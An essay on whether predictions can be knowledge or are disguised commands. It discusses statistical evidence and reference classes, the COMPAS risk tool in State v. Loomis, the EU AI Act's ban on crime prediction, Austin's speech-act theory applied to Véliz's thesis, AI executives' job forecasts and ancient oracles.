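The sensitivity test is stricter, and probably too strict for forecasts. In 1987 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel pointed out that someone who left ice cubes in the sun hours ago knows that they have melted, although she would believe this even if by some fluke they had not. Iacona's neighbour, who knows that Mr Brown will take his ten o'clock walk, is in the same position. If sensitivity were necessary for knowledge, we would know almost nothing about the future. Enoch and colleagues claim only that, other things being equal, a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one. Some legal theorists prefer a related condition, safety, which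 a belief meets only if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend sensitivity against it in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). The official's guess that Neil will stay out of trouble fails the safety condition because it could easily be false, since 300 people with his score reoffended.

Enoch and colleagues argue that a court should not care whether it has knowledge. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only when it knows, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They distrust bare statistics because convicting on them weakens the incentive to obey the law. Suppose 98% of a stadium crowd has climbed the fence and courts convict on that figure alone. John, who is still outside, will face conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so he may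 as well climb the fence too.

That argument applies to risk scores with some force, because most of their inputs are already fixed. Neil can't shorten his record now. The argument applies less to someone at the start of a criminal career, who gains a reason to keep their record short.

Other writers doubt that the law should distrust statistics at all. The legal scholar Richard Schmalbeck, in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replied that Thomson's main argument was unconvincing. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) describes an area of law in which courts already treat statistics as enough. When a worker with leukaemia sues over a chemical, doctors often can't tell from his body whether the chemical caused the disease, but they can show that exposed workers fall ill, say, two and a half times as often as others. At that rate, 60% of the cases among exposed workers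 would not have happened without the chemical, and the worker may win although nobody knows whether his case is one of them.

Thomson's account of saying "I know" also bears on Neil. A speaker who says it invites the listener to rely on her, and the more the listener stands to lose if the claim is false, the surer the speaker ought to be that she has a guarantee. "I know there's cold chicken in the icebox" needs little checking if the worst outcome is a wasted walk to the kitchen. Thomson's listeners bear the loss themselves, but when a judge or lender relies on a risk score, the person scored bears most of the loss, so the judge's or lender's own caution offers that person little protection.

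### Which group is he in?

The step from the frequency to Neil has a further difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Neil belongs to many groups, and they have different rates of reoffending. Suppose that the probation service's 1,000 people divide up as follows:

| Group that includes Neil | People | Reoffended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with his score | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
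| Under 25 | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| With a job | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Under 25 and with a job | 150 | 36 | 24% |

All four rates are correct. A model that used only age would give Neil 45%, a model that used only jobs would give him 20%, and both would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 people. If a judge refuses release above 40%, whether Neil is released depends on which model the state bought.

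The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. That favours 24%. But 36 out of 150 is a small sample, and the long-run rate behind it could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 31%. Narrowing the group further makes the estimate less reliable. If five of the 150 also have a brother in prison and three of those five reoffended, the rate is 60%, but if one of the three had not, it would be 40%. The narrowest group contains only Neil. Its rate is either 0% or 100%, and the official doesn't yet know which.

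A machine-learning model automates this compromise between narrow groups and reliable numbers, often very well. It can't eliminate the problem, because its developers still choose which facts to record and whose records to learn from.

A dispute of this kind arose in England in 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams and the exam regulator used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. An outstanding pupil at a school with weak results could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done. Véliz recalls in McBrien and colleagues that students marched against the algorithm and the government backed down.

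### Knowing a probability

Most theories of knowledge deal with full beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining. Sarah Moss (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof*, argues that a degree of belief can be knowledge too. Easwaran (2018), reviewing her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that she replaces the proposition, the usual object of belief and knowledge, with what she calls "probabilistic content". On this view, you can know that a fair coin about to be tossed is 50% likely to land heads, in the same sense in which you know that it is raining.

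The idea is substantive, because a degree of belief can fail to be knowledge in the same ways as a full belief. In a 2013 article, Moss imagined a study that sends participants letters telling them how likely it is that they find a friend attractive. Disgruntled assistants have been sending nearly everyone fake letters, but Alice happens to get a genuine one and concludes that she probably finds Bert attractive. Her conclusion is correct and she has good grounds for it, but she was lucky, so she doesn't know even the probability. Similarly, an official may know that Neil is 30% likely to reoffend if the figure comes from a carefully tested model, but not if it comes from a carelessly built model that happens to give the same figure.

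This is the best answer to the claim that forecasts are only guesses. It also explains how 30% and 24% can both be reasonable. Someone who has seen how a coin landed no longer thinks heads is 50% likely, but it is still reasonable for someone who hasn't seen it to think so. Similarly, the official's 30% fits the evidence she had, and a colleague who also knew Neil's age and job should have said 24%. But this means the number depends on what the official has learned as well as on Neil, so "he is a 30% risk" means much less than people usually think.

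Moss's account doesn't settle the question in favour of risk scores either. She holds that a civil claimant must give the court a degree of belief above 50%, and that this belief must be knowledge. She also argues that we have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. A juror who takes that possibility seriously and can't rule it out doesn't even know that the defendant is probably liable. The same duty seems to apply to Neil's official. Critics reply that what the official knows shouldn't depend on how she ought to treat people.

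The philosopher Eleonora Cresto takes the middle position that algorithmic predictions in law can justify a degree of belief but can't give knowledge. In practice, her view differs less from Moss's than it seems to, because both require good grounds for the probability.

### Trusting a model nobody can read

Reliabilists say the official can have good grounds even if she has no idea how the model works. On their view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, and people can rely on a thermometer without understanding it. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They listed four grounds for treating a simulation as reliable: tests of the program and comparisons of its results with data, checks that small changes in the assumptions don't overturn the results,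 a track record of success and failure in earlier uses, and the judgement of experts. In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI, adding that a doctor who is justified in believing an output still has to decide separately whether to act on it.

This seems right but incomplete. Requiring an explanation of every output would also rule out many drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing exactly how they work. But a process can be reliable for some cases and not for others. Suppose the probation model learned from a national sample, and only 15% of people with Neil's score reoffend in his county because it has good drug treatment and plenty of jobs. The model may still rank the county's residents correctly from safest to riskiest. But the official who reads 30% on Neil's form believes a figure that is double the local rate for his score, and nothing on the form shows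 the error.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a general version of this problem for reliabilism in 1998. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, such as using this model, using it in this state, or using it on young men with jobs. The model may be reliable for some of these types and unreliable for others, and reliabilism doesn't determine which type matters. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the model's accuracy instead of to Neil.

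### Loomis and COMPAS

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from one to ten on COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violence. All three scores were high risk. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

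He appealed on the grounds that he couldn't check a secret formula, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the tool took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. Judges may use the scores to steer low-risk offenders away from prison, to set the terms of supervision, and as one factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a score must also carry written warnings:

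- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately put minority offenders in the high-risk group.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular updating.
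- The developers did not design it for sentencing.

These limits would probably have changed nothing for Loomis. Horne had listed the score among his reasons for ruling out probation, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted his later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it.

The warning about groups is also confusing. If group data revealed nothing about Loomis, it had no place in his sentencing, and if it did reveal something, the warning is false as worded. Enoch and colleagues make this point about all such evidence. They argue that statistics and eyewitnesses both indicate something about the individual, and that calling only one of them "individual" renames the problem without solving it. A better warning would state how many people with this score did and did not reoffend, where, and when. An example from Wisconsin's own corrections department shows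 why judges need this information. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent.

The reference class was at issue in the case. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the tool used sex. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, and the state believed it compared men only with other men.

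The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. One common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the studies that the state cited in *Loomis*, the values for COMPAS ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found a value of 0.70, the conventional standard, for the general reoffending scale and a lower value for the violence scale.

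The best-known later test used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected from Broward County, Florida. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS correctly predicted whether someone would be rearrested within two years about 65% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right about 55% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. A score with this accuracy is useful information about a group, but very weak information about an individual such as Eric Loomis.

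### The European ban

Unlike the Wisconsin court, the European Union has banned some predictions of crime. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act prohibits using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. It also prohibits selling a system for this purpose. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force in 2026. Since August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

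The Act's preamble bases the prohibition on the presumption of innocence and states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. Its examples of insufficient grounds include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The prohibition exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

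That exception is close to Thomson's distinction, since a fingerprint match is causally connected to a particular burglary and a type of car is not. But the word "solely" makes the ban much narrower. Neil's criminal record is a fact about his behaviour, and an official reads his score alongside other papers, so a tool like COMPAS would probably fall into the Act's high-risk category, which allows use under conditions. The ban therefore covers cases that hardly anyone defends and leaves judges to decide how much weight a score may carry, as in Wisconsin.

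### Contesting a forecast

In her 2026 TED talk, *Beware the Power of Prediction*, Véliz says that an applicant whom a lender refuses because of a prediction can't contest the refusal at all. Her preference for clear criteria over predictions rests on this claim. Her reason, she told McBrien and colleagues, is that predictions can be neither verified nor falsified.

Loomis could correct any errors in the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could also call an expert and argue that other facts outweighed the score. The Wisconsin corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. But Loomis couldn't see how the tool weighed his answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated that as a trade secret. Such secrecy is a business choice that doesn't depend on whether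 a decision uses prediction. A lender could publish every weight in its model, or keep a simple income rule secret. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons.

Findings of fact did not protect Loomis much either. The plea deal allowed the court to consider the shooting charges at sentencing although prosecutors had dropped them. Loomis had the chance to argue his side, but Horne decided that his account was "inconsistent with the facts" and counted the shooting against him, though no jury had heard the case.

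Part of Véliz's complaint still holds. A witness who saw Loomis elsewhere could have refuted the claim that he was in the car, but no witness can refute a forecast of 30%. If Neil stays out of trouble for two years, he is one of the 700 the forecast allowed for, and if a parole board keeps him in prison because of his score, nobody finds out what he would have done. He can challenge only the rate for his group or his place in it, and the records he would need belong to the state or the developer. California's researchers showed in 2007 that the evidence for COMPAS was poor, which no prisoner working alone could have done. So scores can be tested, but mostly by institutions, and an individual can contest one only if an institution has tested it and published the results.

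Predicting for populations instead of individuals, as Véliz proposes, doesn't remove the difficulty. A listener who summarised her talk on a privacy forum gave the example of a health system that offers mammograms only from age 45, because breast cancer is rarer before then. That rule is based on a population, and it is wrong for a 21-year-old who finds a lump.

### Human forecasters

Defenders of risk scores reply that without them judges usually rely on a hunch. The Wisconsin Supreme Court shared their concern, observing that the system had often left questions about treatment and supervision to "a judge's intuition". But a judge's hunch about Loomis is no more sensitive to what he will do than a score is. It also depends on a reference class, the defendants the judge has seen before, which nobody has written down.

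Research on accuracy goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the clinicians in at most 16%.

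The most careful comparison of judges with a model is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City. Judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers estimated that releasing people by the model's ranking could cut missed appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed appearances.

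These estimates had to overcome the problem that Véliz calls a perfect crime: nobody knows whether a defendant whom the judge jailed would have come back. Cases reached strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues could use the lenient judges' records to see what happened to people whom strict judges would have jailed. The solution is clever, but it can't reveal much about defendants whom nearly every judge jails, and its results are simulated. Kentucky began requiring judges to consult risk scores in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits.

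The gap between people and models also varies with the tool. Dressel and Farid asked people recruited online, most of them presumably without legal training, to predict rearrest from short descriptions of defendants in the Broward County records. Individually they were right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of twenty did as well as COMPAS. A later study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people did much worse than the algorithms when they received no feedback on their earlier guesses, as is normal for judges.

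The sociologist Rona-Tas (2020) argues that people still have good reasons to prefer human judgement in credit, college admissions and criminal justice. One of the better reasons is that a person can notice something the model never recorded. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema every Tuesday and has just broken his leg. Any formula would predict a visit, but anyone who saw the plaster cast would know better. This is evidence of Thomson's causal kind, and Wisconsin's 10% of overrides are meant for such cases. But in 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians find such exceptions too often, and make their predictions worse by overruling the formula.

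The comparison with human judgement supports using a formula over a hunch, but it doesn't justify keeping the formula secret. If two inputs do as well as COMPAS, secrecy adds very little accuracy. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors and publishes the weights. A defendant can redo the sum and point out an arrest that belongs to somebody else. If he is 22, he also gets extra points for his age, which he can't contest.

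## Evidence from language and history: whether a prediction is a command

An order such as "shut the door" can be wise, rude or badly timed, but it can't be true, and people can know only what is true. So if a prediction is really an order phrased as a description, calibration and reference classes are irrelevant, because accuracy can't turn an order into knowledge. Véliz makes roughly this claim and supports it with examples from everyday speech and the history of oracles.

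### What people do by speaking

Véliz takes her framework from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1955, published after his death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin began with sentences that people use to do something rather than describe it. A registrar who pronounces two people married is marrying them, and someone who says "I promise to pay" has promised. He came to think that describing is also something people do, like warning, guessing and ordering. So he stopped sorting sentences into descriptions and actions and asked instead what a speaker does in any one utterance.

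Suppose a man tells a friend, "There's a bull in that field." Austin called saying a sentence with a certain meaning the locutionary act. The man has also warned her, or perhaps only described the scenery, and this is the illocutionary act. His remark may also frighten her into turning back, and frightening her is the perlocutionary act.

Austin's rough test for telling illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones is that a speaker can usually perform an illocutionary act by naming it. "I warn you that there's a bull" is a warning, but "I frighten you that there's a bull" isn't English, because the speaker doesn't control whether the listener is frightened. Ordering is illocutionary by this test, since "I order you to leave" is an order even if nobody moves, but getting somebody to leave is not.

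Philosophers call orders and requests directives, meaning utterances whose point is to get somebody to do something. Many other utterances also lead people to act. "Your house is on fire" will send most people running, but its point is to inform them.

### Rain, exams and the future of AI

In her essay on the Oracle of Delphi, Véliz calls predictions speech acts that are "closer to commands than descriptions", and adds that people who believe them and act accordingly are obeying them. The thesis of *Beware the AI Prophets*, an October 2026 podcast from The Maybe, is that every prediction is a command disguised as a description. Elsewhere she claims less. She told McBrien and colleagues that "many" predictions are veiled commands, and in her book, as quoted in The Philosopher, she writes that predictions are "often" power moves. The weaker versions are much easier to defend, but they leave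 open whether any particular risk score is a command.

Her simplest example is rain. If she tells McBrien that it will rain tomorrow, she says, she is really telling him to take his umbrella, or to cancel or postpone an event. On the podcast she gave another example, that they shouldn't go for a walk. But these are all different orders. A soldier who hears "halt" knows what the sergeant wants, while people can respond to the same forecast of rain in different ways. A farmer puts off watering, a shopkeeper moves the umbrellas to the front of the shop, and a small child looks for her boots. None of them has disobeyed anyone. Each has combined the forecast with something they already wanted, which the forecaster may know nothing about.

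In the right context, a prediction can also be an instruction. A mother who looks at the umbrella stand and says "It's going to rain" is telling her son to take an umbrella, just as "Can you pass the salt?" is a request. The philosopher John Searle called these indirect speech acts. They work because speaker and hearer both know what the speaker wants. Nobody at a weather service wants anything in particular from the people who check its app, so its forecasts don't work this way.

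Véliz's example of the student is more persuasive. Telling a student "you're terrible and you're gonna fail", she says, is a very different act from telling them they are brilliant, and both remarks are likely to affect the result. Perhaps they are, but that effect is perlocutionary, meaning it is a consequence of the remark and doesn't make the remark a command. If the remark were an order to fail, a student who failed would have obeyed it, and one who studied out of spite and passed would have disobeyed it, and neither description fits. The remark is closer to what Austin called a verdictive, such as a jury's verdict or an umpire's call. Austin noted that verdictives need not be final and can include estimates and appraisals. Véliz herself says that predicting an individual's future amounts to passing a verdict, which seems a better word than command because a verdict can be mistaken and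 can ruin somebody without telling them to do anything.

Véliz classes an executive's announcement that everyone will use AI for everything as marketing. In Véliz and Green, she adds that he isn't calculating whether it is true. This may well be right about many executives, but whether the announcement is an order depends on more than the motive.

### Orders in the future tense

Anscombe gave the standard example of an order that looks like a prediction. A doctor says to a patient, in the nurse's hearing, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor is telling the patient what will happen and ordering the nurse to do it. He is expressing a decision, not an estimate based on how often nurses take patients to theatre.

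Grammar can't settle whether a sentence about the future is a prediction. Anscombe asked how the speaker would justify it. People justify a prediction with evidence that the thing will happen, and an order with reasons why it would be good to make it happen. In her example, a doctor tells a patient in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor is giving an order, so if the patient asks why, the doctor will mention the patient's appendix. A porter who has watched the ward for years might say the same sentence as a prediction, and explain that the nurse always takes people down at about this time.

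If someone asks the executive why everyone will use AI for everything, "The number of users has doubled every year" would be evidence, even if weak. "Because it will make your firm more productive, so start now" would be a sales pitch. Executives often give both kinds of answer in one speech, and Véliz is right to listen for the sales pitch. A lender who has to explain an estimated default risk of 20% can only point to the records of past borrowers, so by Anscombe's test a risk score is a very clear example of an estimate.

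The doctor's sentence is also an order only because the nurse works under him. If the patient said the same words to her, they would be a guess or a joke.

### Whether a prediction can be false

The contrast between shopper and detective also applies to orders. If a doctor says that a nurse will do something and she goes to lunch instead, we would say that she ignored the doctor, not that the doctor made a wrong prediction. If a porter had said the same thing, the porter's prediction would have been wrong.

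In *On Predicting*, Cariani tests whether a sentence is a prediction by asking whether a narrator could later add, "That prediction turned out to be wrong." The line fits a passenger who says that the plane will land on time. It doesn't fit someone who looks out of the window and says that it's raining, or the command "Clean your room", even if the room stays untidy. It does fit Muhammad Ali's forecast of "no contest", which was still a prediction even though he wanted to intimidate Frazier.

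Cariani also points out that predictions needn't concern the future. Simona sits a test at nine and leaves on holiday. The test is marked at once, but her friends haven't heard the result, and one of them says, "I predict that she passed." Nobody can order Simona to have passed a test this morning, so this prediction, at least, can't be a command. Much predictive AI also estimates facts that are already settled, such as whether a card payment was fraudulent or whether a scan shows a tumour.

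Predictions also vary in how firmly they commit the speaker. A speaker can say "I predict that she will win, but I don't know that she will." "She will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds absurd, because someone who says flatly that she will win has vouched for it. Similarly, the holder of a lottery ticket may predict from the odds alone that it won't win, but shouldn't flatly assert it. Matthew Benton and John Turri, whose account Cariani builds on, argue that an act is a prediction because of the standard that applies to it. They tie that standard to reasonable expectation, which is weaker than knowledge. Predicting something without grounds to expect it breaks this rule, whereas a teacher can properly order a class to be quiet without expecting it to obey.

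This supports a narrower complaint about executives. An executive who tells an audience that AI will be doing their jobs, without saying "I think" or "I predict", is vouching for something nobody is in a position to know. Véliz dislikes the word "inevitable" for a similar reason. Both complaints are about overclaiming, which requires the speaker to be making a claim.

Véliz could answer that her point is that predictions can disguise commands. A statement that is true or false can also be an order, as the doctor's was. That's correct, so these tests don't prove that no prediction is a command. They do show that any command is additional to the prediction and depends on who is speaking, to whom, and with what authority.

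The thesis that a prediction is a command is strongest on the question of authority. H. L. A. Hart observed that a commander wants the hearer to act because the commander said so, without weighing the matter afresh. Someone who accepts a forecast on the forecaster's word has also stopped weighing the evidence, though she still has to decide what to do about it. A patient who believes a gloomy prognosis may give up smoking or take it up again. But if an employer has told someone to act on every forecast, she has nothing left to decide, and a forecast is hard for her to tell from an order.

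### Who would be giving the order

A command needs someone to give it. When a probation model estimates Neil's risk of reoffending at 30%, the obvious candidates for that role are the model, the firm that sells it and the probation service.

The model is the least plausible source of a command. Cariani distinguishes acts of prediction, which somebody has to perform, from the sense in which special relativity predicts that a twin in a fast rocket will have a slower clock, which just follows from the theory. Neil's score is more like the theory's prediction. The 30% follows from the fitted function and his record even if nobody opens the file, in which case nobody has received an order.

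Chatbots are a harder case because they produce sentences. Véliz's example is a language model that says everyone will be using language models in business in the future, which she hears as encouragement to fulfil its creators' vision. The usual objection is that warning, promising and ordering require a speaker who wants the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention, and that a language model wants nothing. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion that don't depend on feelings. The outputs must have the function of describing things, and other people must be able to sanction the speaker for getting them wrong. They think a model trained only to continue text fails the first condition, and that one trained further for correctness may pass it but still fails the second. But Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022)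 that a machine could perform speech acts under some conditions, because having objectives may be enough.

Véliz is one of the sceptics. She told Green that chatbots mimic the language of empathy without feeling anything and produce sentences without regard to truth, and elsewhere she argues that only human beings are moral agents. A system that can't care whether its sentences are true presumably can't care whether anyone obeys them either, so on her view any command must come from people.

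The firm is a better candidate, because companies do speak through software. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the statement and awarded him about C$650 in damages. But a company can be responsible for a sentence without having meant it as an order. Véliz's chatbot may have produced its forecast because many people say such things on the web. Showing that the forecast expressed the company's wishes would require evidence about how the company trained the chatbot.

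Institutions issue real orders, though usually not to the person the forecast describes. Suppose a screening model gives a job applicant a 20% chance of doing well. The vendor's software shows the recruiter a red bar marked "not recommended", and the employer has told recruiters to reject everyone with a red bar. The 20% is an estimate, the label is the vendor's advice to the employer, and the order is the employer's instruction to the recruiter. The applicant is rejected but isn't commanded to do anything. The doctor's sentence worked similarly, since he addressed the patient but the nurse had to obey.

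It matters where the order comes from, because the employer could change the rule without changing the estimate. Véliz warned McBrien that opaque machines let officials say "it wasn't me. It was the algorithm", and she insisted that people are the responsible agents. Calling the prediction a command makes that excuse easier.

### Executives on AI and jobs

Technology executives are the clearest candidates for Véliz's thesis, since they are identifiable, direct employees and own shares. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey cut about 4,000 jobs at his payments company, Block, and credited its AI tools (Fortune, 2026). He told shareholders that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. When he spoke about Block, Dorsey was like the doctor, expressing a decision that his managers then had to carry out, but about other companies he could only predict, like the porter. Still, his remark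 that "most companies are late" comes close to a directive, because telling people they're late is a familiar way of telling them to hurry.

Some statements that powerful people make about the future are announcements of their own plans, not estimates or orders. Véliz cites Hannah Arendt's comparison of tyrants' predictions with a murderer's announcement that his victim will be dead tomorrow. It makes no sense to debate the murderer's evidence, because he is saying what he is going to do, and the right response is to rescue the victim. A software company that says its assistant will be in every office program, and then puts it there, is also announcing a plan, and people who dislike the plan should argue against it.

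Forecasts about the whole economy are different, because no executive can simply carry them out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces the best known of them. In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In May 2026 he sounded milder, suggesting that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and get far more done. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

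Connor (2017), in *Telling the Future*, distinguishes prophecy from prediction, which concerns particular events that people can check. He classes prophecy with naming ships and marrying couples, as speech that aims to produce an effect. Prophets avoid dates or keep them open to revision. By that standard, "everyone will use AI for everything" is close to prophecy. Amodei's forecast is a prediction because it gives percentages and a deadline of May 2030, though the word "could" lets him deny that he was wrong if it fails.

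If Amodei's prediction is a command, it's hard to say what it commands. He did openly urge companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the risk, and he has since called for government measures such as wage insurance. But people who warn of something usually hope it won't happen. Véliz (2026) offers a reply in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, an essay published on 15 September 2026. She writes that most predictions contain "veiled orders", and that an executive may be scaring people into giving him more power to control the thing he is making. Some executives may be doing this. But if a reader can find "buy this", "regulate this" and "trust me with this" in the same sentence, choosing between those motives would take evidence from outside it.

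Véliz was responding to two weeks of alarming news about AI. The day before, ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) had carried an Associated Press story on new warnings from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. She refused to name anybody, but her example was a forecast of more than a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, and she explained such claims as executives selling products. Six days earlier, McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) had reported a similar figure, but it covered a decade and came from a researcher replying to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. If she meant that forecast, the wish to sell products is a strained explanation for it.

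Her advice to readers is good. They should ask who is speaking, what the speaker stands to gain, where the number comes from and what evidence supports it. People ask these questions about a claim rather than an order. She also writes that believing predictions uncritically amounts to "obeying in advance", a phrase she takes from the historian Timothy Snyder. In Snyder's *On Tyranny* (2017), people obey in advance when they guess what a repressive government will want and do it before being asked. The phrase fits fairly well a company that cuts its staff because it has heard that everyone else is about to, and in both cases nobody has given an order.

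A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has a stake in it. The philosopher Nigel Warburton, who is sympathetic to Véliz, concedes this in *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly* (The New World). Students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, when he told them that AI would become part of how work is done whatever path they chose. Warburton grants that Schmidt is much more likely than most people to know what comes next in technology, and writes of the gloomier forecasts, "Perhaps they're right." He denies only that the future they describe is inevitable.

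A speaker's interest affects how strong a forecast is as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will halve entry-level office work, and also thinks that an AI executive would forecast it 90% of the time whether or not it was coming. The reader should stay at 40% after hearing the forecast. If the executive would make the forecast 90% of the time when it was coming and only 60% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should move up to 50%. The executive's interest isn't a reason to drop below 40% in either case.

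People's interests don't determine what they forecast. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster in the occupations whose tasks people most often use Claude to automate. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory and Amodei work for the same company, and the quickest way to choose between their forecasts is to look at employment figures.

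### What people heard at Delphi

Véliz argues that AI plays the political role that oracles, seers and astrologers once did, because it presents contestable decisions as facts. In the chapter of her book that Literary Hub published, a visitor climbs to Apollo's temple at Delphi to hear words with "double and triple meanings" that will haunt him long afterwards.

In *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), the classicist Joseph Fontenrose catalogued more than 500 responses that ancient sources attribute to Delphi. He classed only 75 as historical, meaning roughly that they were recorded within a lifetime of the consultation. Most of those are instructions, such as which gods to sacrifice to, or approvals, such as of a new cult or law. Plain predictions are rare, and the riddles come largely from legend and later storytelling. Delphi supposedly told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if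 he attacked Persia, and the empire proved to be his own. Herodotus wrote about a century after the supposed consultation, and Fontenrose did not accept the response as genuine.

Xenophon describes a typical consultation in his memoir. In 401 BC he wanted to join the army of the Persian prince Cyrus, and Socrates sent him to Delphi. Xenophon asked which gods he should sacrifice to for a good journey and a safe return, and came home with their names. Socrates scolded him for not asking whether he should go at all.

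Half a century later the Athenians couldn't agree whether to lease out some sacred land near Eleusis. They wrote the two possible answers on pieces of tin, sealed one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar, and sent envoys to Delphi to ask which jar to follow. The oracle chose the jar with the answer to leave the land alone, though nobody at Delphi could have known which answer was in which jar.

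The historical record partly supports Véliz, since Delphi issued many directives. But visitors had usually asked what to do, and the Pythia, Apollo's priestess, told them openly. The closest thing to a proven abuse of the oracle's power also involved an open command rather than a forecast. According to Herodotus, an exiled Athenian family bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came, on whatever business, to free Athens from its tyrant, and the Spartans eventually did.

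Alexander of Abonoteichus is a better example of false prediction. He ran an oracle on the Black Sea in the second century AD, using a tame snake with a false head that appeared to speak. Véliz recounts that when events proved one of his answers wrong, he destroyed the record and wrote a more suitable one. He also told Marcus Aurelius that Rome would defeat the Marcomanni, a Germanic people, but the army lost. Clients got their own scrolls back with the answers, but Alexander kept the collected record and could make his predictions look more accurate than they were. A firm that advertises its successful forecasts and withholds the rest has much the same advantage.

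### Predicting an emperor's death

Véliz notes that Roman authorities at various times banned prophecies about the emperor's death because they tended to end in his murder. The historian Cassius Dio describes an early ban from AD 11, when Augustus forbade diviners to prophesy to anyone in private, or about anyone's death even with others present. Later jurists made it a capital crime to consult an astrologer about the emperor's life, and the astrologer who answered risked the same penalty.

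Tacitus tells a story that fits her explanation. An astrologer named Ptolemy had assured Otho, a Roman noble, that he would outlive Nero. When he did, Ptolemy began assuring him that he would become emperor. In January of AD 69, Otho had soldiers kill the emperor Galba and took his place. Otho already had the ambition, and the astrologer gave him confidence in it. He wasn't obeying Ptolemy, who had no authority over him. In Austin's terms, the murder was one of the effects of the prophecy.

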